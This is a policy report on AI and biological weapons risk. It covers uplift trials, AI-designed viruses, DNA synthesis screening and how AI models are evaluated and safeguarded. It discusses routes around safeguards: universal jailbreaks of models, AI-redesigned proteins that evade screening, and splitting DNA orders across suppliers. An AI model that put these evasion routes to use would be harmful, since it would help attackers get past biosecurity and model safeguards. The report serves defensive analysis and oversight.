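SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory technique is a weaker barrier than people assume. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of high school students already have.

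The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. But 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices at the computer still failed at DNA assembly. The eight-week trial totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and a determined attacker could practice for much longer. Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest routes is difficult to check in public because that would mean describing the routes.

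Active Site also never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project, and it provided the laboratory, supplies and DNA. An attacker would have to obtain all three without attracting attention. A better chatbot might help with the planning, but it can't supply the materials, so controls on them would still be useful even if lack of knowledge were no longer a barrier.

### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

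The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, because GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements matter most to beginners, who can't recognize a wrong answer or phrase a precise request. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

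No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Such trials are rare because they are slow and hard to staff, a co-author of the Active Site study explained for the research organization METR. The study took four people more than a year, and finding capable staff to run it was the main constraint, more than money (METR, 2026). Developers release new models every few months, so a trial like this will usually describe models that have already been replaced.

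Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial, which compared novices using Reflection AI's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a written plan for reconstructing a virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Because it compared Beam with another available model rather than with the internet, it measured what one more release adds, not what AI adds overall. A model could help a novice a great deal and still add almost nothing to the danger if an equally capable one is already public. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

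Newer models also seem not to have solved the novice's problem. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in the second half of 2026, it asked staff with scientific training to design a harmful agent as an exercise. Reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory and operational details. The model gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and users who didn't know how to do so tended to carry its errors forward. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) similarly found in *LabBench* that leading agents interpret past experiments well but rarely choose the right next experiment.

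A novice today would probably get more help from AI than the participants did in 2025, especially with choices made at a computer, but how much more is unknown. The 2.6-fold ceiling applies to mid-2025 models, so it shouldn't be used to reassure anyone about current ones. Better answers to written questions also don't establish that most beginners could now complete the work.

### Help for trained scientists

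A trained biologist needs less help than a novice to become dangerous, but novices receive most of the attention because there are so many of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, separates AI's effects by type of attacker. A lone novice gains information and troubleshooting advice but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can divide the work among people with different skills. A government program may gain proportionally less because it already has experts, but a small improvement could do more harm if the program also has private data and advanced equipment. The review warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories, since they measure different things.

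Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps experts comes from Anthropic's own tests. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic asked six biologists with doctorates to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each worked with someone skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced better plans than any specialist team. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

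The exercise had no comparison group working without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. Six teams are also too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams using Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

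In an earlier Anthropic trial, for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of their plans was fully workable. This trial also assessed written plans, so there is still no equivalent of the Active Site trial for experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class specialists but could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of making a new kind of weapon.

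That conclusion deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, and it led the company to restrict the model's advanced biology functions. It also means that a study of beginners can't settle how much AI helps overall. If AI mainly helps people who already know how to run experiments, the harm each dangerous person could do may grow faster than the number of such people.

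### AI-designed viruses

In August 2026, *Science* published the full study of the AI-generated virus genomes that researchers had announced the previous September. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, and the engineered viruses killed *E. coli* more effectively than natural ones, according to *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026).

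RAND's podcast on biosecurity rightly calls the result a warning sign, because it shows that a model can propose a whole working genome. But the experiment does not show that a model could do the same for a virus that infects people. Evo 2's training data excluded such viruses, and many of them have much longer genomes. Testing them is also harder. A researcher can see within hours whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, and can discard hundreds of failures at little expense, but cells in a dish can't show how easily a virus would spread from person to person.

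The study also required experts to build and test the designs. A malicious team with a similar success rate would need to obtain and handle hundreds of genomes, and each order would give a supplier another chance to notice. Better models could reduce the number of failures. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, as saying that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance.

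General-purpose AI agents that operate biological models could help experts as well as beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use agents to test far more designs than they could before. That would help a vaccine developer as much as an attacker, and both would still need to confirm the computer's predictions in a laboratory.

### Automated laboratories

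Robots could weaken the argument about hands-on skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated cloud laboratory to improve a method of making proteins without living cells. The model chose experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. Ramakrishnan cautions in *From algorithms to experiments* that this ability may be limited to simpler processes. Another automated system found the best conditions for growing a strain of *E. coli* but not for producing glutamic acid, a more complex task.

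The OpenAI and Ginkgo project provides little direct evidence about biological weapons, because it involved no virus or infection and had a numerical target that the equipment could measure repeatedly. Work on a human pathogen would involve living cells, less predictable failures and strict containment. The project does suggest that a lack of manual skill will matter less for experiments that machines can perform.

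The company that runs a cloud laboratory can check who its customers are and what their experiments involve, much as a DNA supplier can. With automation, an attacker might need less laboratory skill but have to get past these checks. An attacker who owned an automated laboratory would avoid them, but few lone attackers have the money and technical ability to build one.

### What past attacks suggest

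History gives some support to people who emphasize skill and organization. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its repeated attempted attacks with anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. The cult turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and used it to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995. One of its mistakes with anthrax was using a harmless vaccine strain. A modern AI model might well have caught that error, so the case can also support the argument that knowledge matters.

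Other attackers succeeded by avoiding the hardest work or by already having the expertise. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, a common bacterium, and made more than 750 people ill without killing anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, whose training and access would have left little need for a chatbot's help.

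There are too few cases to show which barrier matters most. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it. Uplift studies recruit volunteers and assign them a goal, so they can't estimate how many people want to cause mass death and lack only the ability.

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or made a pathogen without supervision, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. People have consulted chatbots before other kinds of attack. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The case shows that an attacker may use an ordinary commercial chatbot, but explosives are much easier to make than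 a pandemic virus.

The lack of known biological cases is mildly reassuring, since hundreds of millions of people have used capable models for several years. But the most capable models are only months old, and a biological project could take longer. Companies see only what happens on their own systems and don't have to publish every attempt they block. Someone running an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no record with the developer.

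## How well screening catches dangerous DNA orders

A person with a design and good advice from an AI model usually still has to buy the DNA. Screening might stop the sale, but the software can miss a dangerous sequence, and a busy reviewer can approve an order the software correctly flagged.

### How the software decides

Most screening follows the "best match" rule, which HHS recommended to suppliers in 2010. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For every possible stretch of 200 nucleotides in the order, called a window, the software finds the most similar sequence in a large database and checks which organism that sequence comes from. A gene of 1,200 nucleotides contains 1,001 windows. If the closest match to any window comes from a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, the software flags the order.

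The software also translates the DNA into protein, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. A window of 200 nucleotides encodes about 66 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

The rule exempts sequences that also occur in an unlisted organism. Dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless relatives, so a supplier that flagged every shared gene would question many orders for ordinary research. But a gene that contributes to disease can also occur in an unlisted organism, so the exemption lets some worrying sequences through.

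Screening tools add their own steps to this rule. The free Common Mechanism looks for known hazards and best matches to regulated pathogens, then clears genes it recognizes as benign, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. General-purpose software does much worse. Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite a study in which an average of 34 percent of results from BLAST, the search program biologists use every day, wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin.

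The 50-nucleotide window in NSTM-6, which HHS recommended in its revised 2023 guidance, lets suppliers check orders that used to be too small to screen. But 50 nucleotides encode only about 16 amino acids, and a sequence that short is more likely to resemble one in an unrelated organism. In Laird and colleagues' comparison, one tool flagged DNA from a harmless bacteriophage because a 63-nucleotide stretch resembled part of a chikungunya virus protein.

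### From resemblance to function

The best match rule depends on where a sequence comes from, which is only a rough guide to what it does. According to ASPR, the revised HHS guidance therefore recommends a definition that includes every sequence contributing to disease or toxicity, whether or not its source is regulated. Applying that definition requires deciding what each gene does, and specialists disagree even about natural genes. One tool in the NIST comparison cleared a bacterial gene as part of ordinary metabolism, but the database NIST had used listed it as helping the bacterium cause disease.

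A group of suppliers, software developers and scientists has tried to settle such cases. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a collection of 1.1 million test sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, and common laboratory organisms. Four screening systems already agreed on more than 80 percent of them. The group then wrote criteria for the rest. So far, these criteria cover human viruses with pandemic potential, controlled toxins and some classes of low-risk genes. As of June 2026, IFP had found no government that had issued a sufficiently detailed standard of its own.

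A definition based on function would also make more work for suppliers. *Sensitivity study interpreting nucleic acid sequence screening* found that 90 to 92 percent of the sequences it examined carried no risk and 7 to 9 percent were of concern but unregulated. That leaves about 1 percent for regulated sequences of concern, so a supplier that began flagging the unregulated ones could have several times as many orders to review.

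### Checking the customer

Scientists often need DNA from dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, so orders flagged by screening software need further review. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of customer verification. When a new customer signs up, staff check the name against watchlists, confirm the employer and email address, and ask about the purpose of the work. When the software flags an order, staff look for publications or patents that would explain it and may ask for a grant award or biosafety approval. They then ship the order, refuse it or ask more questions.

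In the study's tests, a manual check of a flagged order took 15.6 minutes on average. The best AI model cut that to 2.5 minutes, including a person's review of its report, which explains the savings IFP cites. The model was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the human screeners.

That result doesn't show how well screening catches deception, because the 41 customer profiles described real researchers who weren't trying to deceive anyone. The human screeners were two of the study's coauthors, who had relevant experience but no training for the task. In a small separate test with an invented customer, all ten AI setups caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a fake company as genuine. Nearly all customers are honest, and AI can save time on checking them, but a person should still make the final decision. Honest customers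 with few public records, such as students and start-ups, will probably wait longer whether a person or a model does the checking.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Dangerous orders are rare, so even accurate software produces many false alarms. The table illustrates this with three imaginary suppliers, using invented numbers throughout. Each supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and uses software that catches 97 percent of sequences of concern. Staff spend 15 minutes on each flag.

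| | Supplier A | Supplier B: fewer false alarms | Supplier C: wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders with a sequence of concern | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| True hits | 970 | 970 | 8,730 |
| Share of harmless orders wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 | 1,820 |
| Share of all orders flagged | 3.0% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| False alarms per true hit | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Staff hours per year | 738 | 366 | 2,638 |

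Supplier A's software wrongly flags only 2 percent of harmless orders, but two of every three of its flags are false alarms. Supplier B has half as much work as Supplier A and misses no additional dangerous sequences. Supplier C has few false alarms for each true hit, but it needs more than three times as many staff hours as Supplier A because it considers more sequences worth checking. Laird and colleagues report that suppliers typically flag less than 5 percent of sequences, so Supplier C's workload would be unusual today.

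Nearly all the true hits also come from honest scientists. Suppose one of Supplier A's 1,000 orders came from an attacker, and reviewers wrongly approved one attacker in ten. The chance of stopping that order would be 0.97 × 0.9, or about 87 percent. Reviewers might do worse, since they would see almost 3,000 innocent customers a year and could easily stop expecting an attacker.

Fifteen minutes is also optimistic because it leaves out correspondence with the customer. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 to check the customer behind a flagged order, compared with £0.53 for the sequence. At that rate, customer checks for Supplier A's 2,950 flags would cost about £215,000 a year.

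### NIST's comparison of screening tools

NIST tested six screening tools on 999 DNA fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. Of these, 499 came from disease-related genes in listed bacteria and viruses, and 500 came from harmless bacteria and bacteriophages. Four developers ran their own tools without knowing which fragments were which, and NIST ran the other two.

Each of the six tools caught at least 95.2 percent of the dangerous fragments, and the best caught 99.8 percent. The tools wrongly flagged between 0 and 3.3 percent of the harmless ones. Just over half of those false alarms involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. All six agreed with NIST on 92 percent of the fragments, and a majority vote among them would have classified every fragment correctly.

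These are good results, but NIST deliberately chose clear-cut cases to test for minimum competence. Many of the study's coauthors also develop the tools. Agreement was lower on the later collection of 1.1 million sequences, which included close relatives of controlled pathogens and probably better shows how the tools handle difficult orders.

A tool's performance can also depend on how a supplier sets it up, so NIST has offered suppliers monthly tests since August 2025. Each test has 1,000 sequences, of which 400 are graded: 200 dangerous and 200 harmless. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that as of July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 percent of the dangerous sequences and correctly classified 97.88 percent of all graded sequences.

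To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classify more than 75 percent of the graded set correctly. The second requirement is loose enough that a supplier that caught every dangerous sequence could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones and still pass. NIST has reason to worry more about missed sequences, but that many false alarms would overwhelm a supplier's reviewers. The median also doesn't show how the weakest suppliers performed, and the companies that volunteer for a test are probably better than average. NIST was still developing a 50-nucleotide version of its test set on October 1, 2026, a month before NSTM-6 made that the required length.

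### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a protein that AI has redesigned to look different. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* on October 2, 2025, tested this possibility on a computer. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked with screening companies and DNA suppliers on the study. Every screening system they tested missed some of the redesigned proteins. Khan and Thorat report that the software caught 97 percent after updates.

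The team worked on the problem confidentially for ten months and distributed the fix to DNA companies worldwide before publishing, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. This is a good precedent for handling such discoveries, although it depended on researchers who wanted to help and companies willing to work with them.

The *Science* study didn't establish how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked, because nobody made them. NIST, Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist later tested harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that AI-redesigned versions with a similar predicted structure did not necessarily keep their function. A protein that gets past screening but doesn't work is useless to an attacker. IFP concludes that AI-assisted evasion is not yet the most urgent problem, since an attacker can order from a company that doesn't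 screen. That was a reasonable conclusion about the AI design tools used in the *Science* study, which date from around 2023, but newer tools could change it.

The updated software also did fairly well on short pieces of redesigned proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four tools on about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 sequences. Two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved.

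The team scored each tool on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters. The test somewhat favored the tools because it used only sequences that at least three of the four had already caught at full length. It measured whether cutting up a detectable sequence would hide it, but not how the tools would handle fragments of sequences they had missed at full length.

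### Tests of real suppliers

Good screening software can't help if a supplier doesn't use it or ignores its warnings. In the best-known test, Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT placed suspicious orders with the FBI's knowledge, before the 2024 federal framework took effect. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a customer with no laboratory. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen orders.

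The IGSC replied that the system had worked as intended. The software could have done so if suppliers noticed the sequences and decided to trust the customer. But in that case the customer checks failed, because a basic check should include asking where the work will take place.

Other tests suggest the same, though most of the evidence is secret. In a 2025 study, many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but IFP reports that experts hotly debated the study's method. IFP's guide cites several unpublished studies that support the general finding. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the guide, and they helped with one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. The researchers understandably withheld the results to avoid revealing weaknesses, but this means outsiders can't check them.

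Since Esvelt's test, the 2024 framework has given suppliers a commercial reason to screen, developers have improved their software, and NIST has begun its monthly tests. But according to IFP, later tests found that some of the companies claiming to screen did it poorly. Government testing under NSTM-6 is meant to fix this.

Suppliers did better in a small exercise by NIST in 2025. NIST ordered material containing pieces of mpox and smallpox virus DNA for work on diagnostic tests. One supplier flagged the order and questioned NIST, so the agency placed it with others to see what they would do. Suppliers followed up on nine of the twelve orders. They processed the other three without asking anything, because they didn't screen, judged the sequence safe, or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. Since NIST was in fact legitimate, the exercise doesn't measure how often suppliers would catch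 a customer who lied.

### Problems that better software alone won't solve

An attacker could split an order across several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole sequence. This makes the results for short fragments less reassuring, because Wittmann and colleagues counted a sequence as caught if a tool flagged any of its pieces, and a supplier that receives only one piece can screen only that one.

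The main technical response is a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare orders. IFP says early work on one has begun, and S. 3741 would require a shared system for this purpose. But DNA orders can reveal what a drug company is developing, and Khan and Thorat warn that suppliers could lose customers who worry about their data. Encryption might let a clearinghouse find related orders without exposing the sequences, but the clearinghouse would still miss any piece bought from a company outside the system.

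A clearinghouse would also miss DNA made on benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories. IFP says few are in use and argues that manufacturers should build in screening now, because adding it to thousands of machines later would be far harder. Cryptographic methods can allow screening even on a machine with no internet connection, but built-in screening would mainly cover future machines.

The hardest sequences to screen are those whose function nobody can predict. Software can predict the shape of a long protein and compare it with known toxins, which may reveal a danger that the sequence itself doesn't. Wittmann and colleagues say this won't work for short fragments on their own, and they don't know whether anyone can predict the function of a highly altered protein from 50 nucleotides. Tools that predict function were still in development in July 2026, and none was ready for everyday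 use. For now, AI design tools seem largely unable to make working proteins different enough to evade the updated screening software.

*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting function-based screening with toxins. That seems sensible because a single protein can make a toxin dangerous, whereas a virus depends on many parts working together. Developers will also need much more data about which designed proteins work, and collecting it is becoming practical. NIST and its partners recently measured the activity of about 40,000 AI-designed enzyme variants in just over two months.

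Because the threats keep changing, Khan and Thorat want continual red-team testing, in which friendly testers try to get past the safeguards and report what they find. In its 2025 response to Executive Order 14292, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit research partnership, also recommended that the government support tests by trusted outsiders. Such tests can cover the whole process, from the software to the employee who approves the sale, but a careless report could show attackers what works. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes, so a year-old test result may no longer reflect how well a supplier's screening works.

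### The distance to Sentinel Bio's 2030 targets

Sentinel Bio wants 90 percent of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030, in addition to its goal that more than 80 percent of companies screen orders. It also wants honest customers to have easy access and attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of companies that screen. The IGSC had 40 members in 2025 (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*), and IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so members make up roughly 20 percent of suppliers. The share that screens is higher, because some companies screen without joining.

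Sentinel Bio is right to count companies, because an attacker can choose where to order, and a small company would be enough. Screening coverage looks much better by volume. Hovde and colleagues note that the consortium represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, and the expert estimate they cite implies that suppliers already screen about 80 percent of orders.

Estimates of progress toward the 90 percent target depend on the test used. The median supplier in NIST's monthly tests catches more than 95 percent of dangerous sequences, but those suppliers know they are being tested and don't have to assess a customer. In Esvelt's more realistic test, only 2 of 38 suppliers, about 5 percent, did not ship the fragments. Some of the others may have identified the sequences and shipped them anyway, so the share that identified them could be higher than 5 percent. The test is also several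 years old, but suppliers would need to have improved enormously since then to be close to the target now.

Meeting both targets would still let some dangerous orders through. If 80 percent of companies screened orders and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous one, an attacker who tried three companies at random would be stopped all three times only 37 percent of the time. If screening never missed, that figure would be 51 percent.

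Screening could be measured better without naming the companies that fail. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* laid out a plan to test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 with different kinds of customers and sequences, then brief officials and companies from an anonymized report. If NIST ran a similar test every year and published only the overall pass rate, Congress could see whether screening was improving, and attackers wouldn't get a list of weak suppliers.

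## What biological evaluations of AI models can show

AI models are harder to test for biological risk than DNA suppliers. A tester can check a supplier by ordering a dangerous sequence and seeing whether it arrives, but evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon with a model's help. They instead use substitutes such as exam questions, computer tasks and harmless laboratory work. The usefulness of a law requiring testing would depend on how closely those substitutes match the real danger.

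### The main kinds of test

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model knows what experts know | Whether a user could ask the right question and act on the answer | Hours |
| Long agent task | Whether the model can finish a job with many steps on a computer | Physical work | Hours to days |
| Expert red-teaming | How much dangerous help specialists can get from the model | Beginners, and work at the bench | Weeks |
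| Laboratory trial | Whether people do better practical work with the model | Obtaining materials, and the wish to do harm | Months to more than a year |

Question sets are cheap to run because a computer can grade them. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. One of the most widely used is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on it, while experts scored 22 percent. SecureBio also keeps several question sets private, including one on human pathogens, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Private questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

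Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with its own questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models first matched the institute's experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60 percent. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models did up to 90 percent better than experts.

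Those comparisons depend on who the experts were. The AI Security Institute counted people with at least four years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to PhD holders. Some of these policy specialists probably know less about laboratory work than a practicing biologist, so the models' lead over working scientists may be smaller than reported. The institute also gives its expert score in biology as 38 percent in one place and 40 to 50 percent in another.

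Agent tasks are closer to real work than question sets are. SecureBio has built two sets of agent tasks, and Mueller and Donoughe report mixed results. In the first set, agents could increasingly carry out tasks relevant to biosecurity, in both computational design and laboratory work. In the second, they used protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent across a multi-step design project. A question set would not reveal this inconsistency because it tests each piece of knowledge separately.

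In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its quality. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples of models' guidance to argue that the models can already lead a motivated user toward a biological weapon. But a specialist can recognize a good answer and press the model on a bad one, which the novices in the Active Site trial often couldn't do. Red-teaming is therefore better evidence of how much models help experts than of how much they help beginners. These exercises also tend to involve only a few people, so one generous or skeptical grader can change the result.

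Laboratory trials are the most realistic test, but they are also the least practical to run before a release. The Active Site trial took more than a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and Mythos 5 twelve days later. Requiring a full laboratory trial for each model would in effect ban new models, so release decisions have to rely on faster tests. Laboratory trials can still show afterward how reliable the faster tests are.

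### How a test stops being useful

A good test separates models that could help an attacker from models that couldn't, but it stops doing so once nearly every model scores well. Suppose that every dangerous model scores above 90 percent on a test, and that only 5 percent of harmless models do when the test is new. A score above 90 percent then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 20. If 95 percent of harmless models later score that high, the same score multiplies the odds by only 1.05, so it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

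The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test is around 61 percent, so models still have room to improve, and the test can show that one model knows more virology than another. But a regulator who used the experts' average as the threshold for danger would have to flag every leading model, including the 2025 models that failed to help most novices in the laboratory. Raising the threshold to, say, 70 percent would make the test selective again, but nobody has shown that anything important changes at that score.

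Epoch AI found that models quickly reached the top of public tests. Developers can write harder questions, but these mostly measure expert knowledge, so even an extremely hard exam might not predict how much a model would help a beginner.

### The companies' thresholds

Each leading developer has written down the level of biological capability at which it will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a growing consensus that the critical point comes when a model gives substantial help to non-experts. The Forum also considers defining unacceptable risk as a number based on the likelihood and severity of harm. This would measure what people care about, but nobody can estimate those likelihoods reliably.

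| Company | Main threshold | First treated as reached | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | May 2025, Claude Opus 4, under an earlier version of the threshold | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | July 2025, ChatGPT Agent | Critical: help for an expert to create a dangerous new threat |
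| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | August 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning point below the level | None in biology |

OpenAI called its first High rating a precaution, as Anthropic had called its protections for Opus 4, and neither decision required proof that a model had helped anyone. Shortly before OpenAI's rating, its executives had said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk tier, as Fortune (2025) reported.

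The tests behind the Opus 4 decision covered every level except a full laboratory trial. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists questions about virology and biological weapons, computational biology tasks, a test of whether the model could help evade DNA screening, expert red-teaming and a trial of written attack plans. The protections that followed included filters aimed narrowly at help with weapons, which did not affect most biology questions.

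*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of models' safeguards, reports that OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating, but for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, without a press release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets out safeguards and a recommended standard of security for each critical capability level.

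Anthropic treats all its recent models as having reached CB-1, so the lower thresholds no longer distinguish among its leading models, and its main decisions now concern CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It later judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, again "with some uncertainty", and released the public version with the same biological safeguards as before.

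Some of these judgments rest on comparisons between models. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 posed effectively the same biological risk as Opus 4.6, and thought Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. It assessed Opus 5 as no riskier than Mythos 5. Comparing models is quick and usually sensible, but a mistake about one model can carry over to the next. Mythos 5 is also a weak reference point because Anthropic was unsure about it.

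AI companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a threshold for new biological and chemical weapons that was updated two months after a model had approached the old one. A clearer definition may well have been needed, since the evaluators were struggling to apply the old one, but the timing is a good argument for having someone outside the company approve such changes.

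### SecureBio's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them, which is reasonable when the subject is how someone might make a weapon, but readers then can't check the most important evidence. For the February 2026 report, Anthropic let SecureBio read the unredacted chemical and biological material on Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio's Andrew Liu published the results and called the review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

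The material covered more than test scores. Anthropic divided it into two threats, known weapons and new ones. The part on known weapons includes evidence about "universal jailbreaks" and how the company fixes them. These jailbreaks are methods of questioning that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects at once. The part on new weapons covers how people use the models, what the models can do, and what Anthropic does to reduce the risk. A reviewer could therefore examine the whole argument, from what the model can do to how much danger remains after the safeguards.

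An outsider with access to the full text can judge whether the hidden evidence supports the public conclusion, but would need more than the text to find evidence that the company never collected. To learn whether Opus 4.6 would do better with more computing time, for example, a reviewer would need to run the model as well as read about it.

SecureBio was well qualified for the job because it had designed several of the tests that developers use. But Mueller and Donoughe, who lead its AI work, report that it also licenses its tests to several frontier companies and has supplied them with training data and assessments before release. These ties give it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers and to think well of its own tests. Few other groups have the necessary expertise, so a regulator would probably have to pay reviewers itself to avoid this conflict of interest.

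Outside review of biological risk is not yet routine. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, such as acting without permission, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological risk. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic did not request an outside audit for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An audit would have been especially useful then because Anthropic was finding it harder to tell whether its models had reached CB-2.

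### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test measures how much help a model can give. Evaluators usually run it with the safeguards off, since refusals would hide the model's knowledge. A safeguard test measures whether a determined user can get that help from the product on sale. A regulator needs both results to judge a closed model, which runs only on the company's computers, because strong safeguards may make a very capable model fairly safe, and a model with little relevant knowledge may be harmless even if its safeguards are weak.

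Safeguard tests have no natural passing score. Anthropic's standard in 2025 required its protections to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and set seven criteria, but the company acknowledged that a precise target for robustness was difficult to find. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests may be enough against someone who tries twice, but not against someone who tries a thousand wordings. The AI Security Institute finds that safeguards are improving but still have vulnerabilities.

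Blocking more questions isn't always better. *BioTIER* criticizes most existing tests for failing to separate catastrophic requests from ordinary research that could have a harmful use. It sorts questions by level of risk and recommends different access rules for each level.

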